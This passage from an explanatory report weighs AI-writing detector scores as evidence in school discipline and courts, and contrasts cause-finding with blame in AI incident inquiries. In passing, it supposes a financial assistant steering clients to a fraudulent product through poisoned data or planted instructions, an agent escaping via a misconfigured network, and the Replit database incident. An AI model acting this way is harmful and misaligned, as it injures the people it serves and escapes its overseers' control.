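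*Harris v. Adams* (2024), a case about a Massachusetts high school student, is an example of stronger evidence. Turnitin had flagged the student's history project, but the teacher also found that the student had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while most classmates had spent seven to nine hours, and that the project cited books that don't exist. The judge refused to order the school to change its penalty and thought the school had the stronger argument on the facts. The short editing time alone might mean that the student drafted elsewhere, but language models often invent books, and a student working unaided has little reason to cite one that doesn't exist. With this evidence, the school's case would have been nearly as strong without the Turnitin flag.

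### Universities that dropped their detectors

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and calculated that a 1% false-positive rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. Vanderbilt also complained that Turnitin had not explained how the detector worked. Australian Catholic University dropped the same tool in March 2025. The broadcaster ABC reported that the university had recorded almost 6,000 misconduct allegations in 2024, about nine in ten of them related to AI, and had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. Washington State University dropped the detector in February 2026, citing a calculation similar to Vanderbilt's.

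Universities have reasonable arguments for keeping a detector. The best detectors rarely flag prose written without AI. Without a detector, teachers would still suspect students, but they would rely on their own impressions or on a chatbot, and both seem to be worse. A detector can also prompt an instructor to check drafts that show what happened. But the detector most universities buy, Turnitin's, has had much less independent testing than Pangram or GPTZero. Detectors also mostly catch students who take no precautions, because a humanizer can defeat detection.

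A university could use a detector to measure how common AI writing is without accusing anyone. Suppose it flags 12% of a year's essays, and tests on known essays give a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%. If p is the share of essays that models wrote,

0.12 = 0.80p + 0.01(1 − p), so p = 0.11 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 14%.

This lets the university correct for errors it can't identify in individual essays. It would still need to decide how to count polished essays. It would also need to remove students' names before running the test, because otherwise somebody will eventually look up who was flagged.

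### Finding causes and assigning blame

Air-crash investigators separate causes from blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board looks for the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes. Federal law bars litigants from using the board's accident report in a suit for damages, although they can use the investigators' factual reports. This is meant to let people explain their mistakes without making the case against themselves. Prosecutors or claimants who want to hold someone responsible have to build their own case.

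An inquiry into causes needs complete records, experts who can rerun the system, and staff who will talk freely. It can act on possible causes. For example, investigators might think the financial assistant steered clients toward a fraudulent product because of poisoned training data (40% likely), a corrupted document (20%), planted instructions (15%), a model update (15%) or weak transaction checks (10%). A safety team can fix all five problems without knowing which one was responsible.

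A court deciding on the balance of probabilities couldn't find that any one of the five possible causes led to the loss. It might still find against a party responsible for several of them. If the model's provider supplied the training data and issued the update, the chance that one of its acts was the cause is 55%. The claimant would also have to show that the provider owed a duty and should have foreseen the danger, and the provider would be entitled to see the evidence and answer it. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the cause, there may be nobody liable, though the cause is still important to a safety team.

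When an AI company publishes its own investigation, admitting that a misconfigured network let an agent escape helps other companies but also gives the victim's lawyers something to quote. This may be one reason such reports describe the model's conduct in more detail than who approved the settings. In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 removes part of the disincentive to make repairs, because claimants generally can't use a later safety measure to prove negligence. If a customer had sued Replit in federal court, they couldn't have used the company's later separation of its databases to prove that the earlier design was careless.

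Investigators should decide at the start whether they are trying to establish what happened and how to prevent it, or who is responsible. If one inquiry has to serve both purposes, it can publish its findings on the first and leave a separate body to decide who is responsible.

### Three positions on detector results

Excluding detector results from all disciplinary cases and trials would discard the strongest results along with the weakest. A flag from a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 unaided essays is much better evidence than most of what a disciplinary panel hears. Some people would still exclude all detector results. Their best argument is that a score influences everyone who sees it, including the teacher who reads the essay afterwards, and that nobody can fully correct for this. They can also point out that the vendor may change the software before the hearing.

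Others would admit a detector score only alongside other evidence. Washington State required this before it cancelled its contract, and Wang and colleagues take a similar view of digital evidence in court. This protects students when a score is the only evidence against them. But requiring other evidence doesn't make the detector reliable, and a panel that has seen the score may be too quick to conclude that the rest of the evidence supports it. The rule works only if the other evidence is persuasive without the score, as the edit history and citations to nonexistent books were in *Harris*.

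The third position is to admit a detector result when someone has measured the error rates for the case at hand. The note to the revised Rule 707 leans toward this position, and PCAST took it on fingerprint and firearms evidence. It can admit good detectors and exclude bad ones. But a disciplinary panel can't afford to commission a study for each essay, and a university might run one test and apply the results to everything.

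At Adelphi, the first and third positions would have excluded the 100% score, since nobody had tested that version of Turnitin on tutored work by first-year students. The second would have admitted it with the professor's remarks about advanced prose. If there had been good test results for both tutored and unaided essays, only the first position would have excluded the score.

The strongest basis for punishing someone is probably measured error rates combined with separate evidence about how the person worked. Requiring both would be excessive before asking a student to show drafts.

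### What each use would require

The table applies the earlier sections' methods to four uses. Validation has the most support from official bodies. PCAST asked for it in forensic science, and the revised Rule 707 and Ontario's draft call for evidence of reliability. PCAST also urged forensic laboratories to pursue blind testing, and the Houston center has shown that it is workable. But applying it to disciplinary panels and transcript searches extends their ideas, and the lists of factors for judges in the Rule 707 note and Ontario's draft do not include blind testing.

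| Use | Validation | Blind testing | Disclosure | Closest existing proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening many essays or transcripts | False flags per person over a whole year or degree, and misses on current models | Items of known origin mixed into the ordinary flow | That screening happens, and with which tool and threshold | Houston center's hidden samples |
| University discipline | Errors on similar coursework, including essays with permitted help | Disguised cases that test the panel as well as the tool | Full output, version and all other runs, before the hearing | PCAST on validation; Washington State on never relying on a score alone |
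| Court | The same, with proof to the judge that the method probably works on this kind of evidence | The examiner's own record on blind tests | Notice before trial, and access for the opposing expert | Revised Rule 707; Ontario's draft |
| Incident review | Hit rate of any transcript search, and control edits in any reruns | Invented incidents planted before filtering | Complete records for outside investigators, with redactions marked | METR on records and outside investigators |

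People can easily reuse a result for a purpose it wasn't produced for. Suppose a university screens every first-year essay to see how common AI use is, and two years later an instructor uses one student's old flags to support a new accusation. The university tested the tool for estimating overall AI use, the vendor may have retired that version, and the student never knew there were flags to contest. The Rule 707 note calls using a system for purposes its makers didn't intend "function creep". To use the old flags fairly, the university would need to meet the requirements for discipline, which it probably can't do without that version of the tool and the original file.
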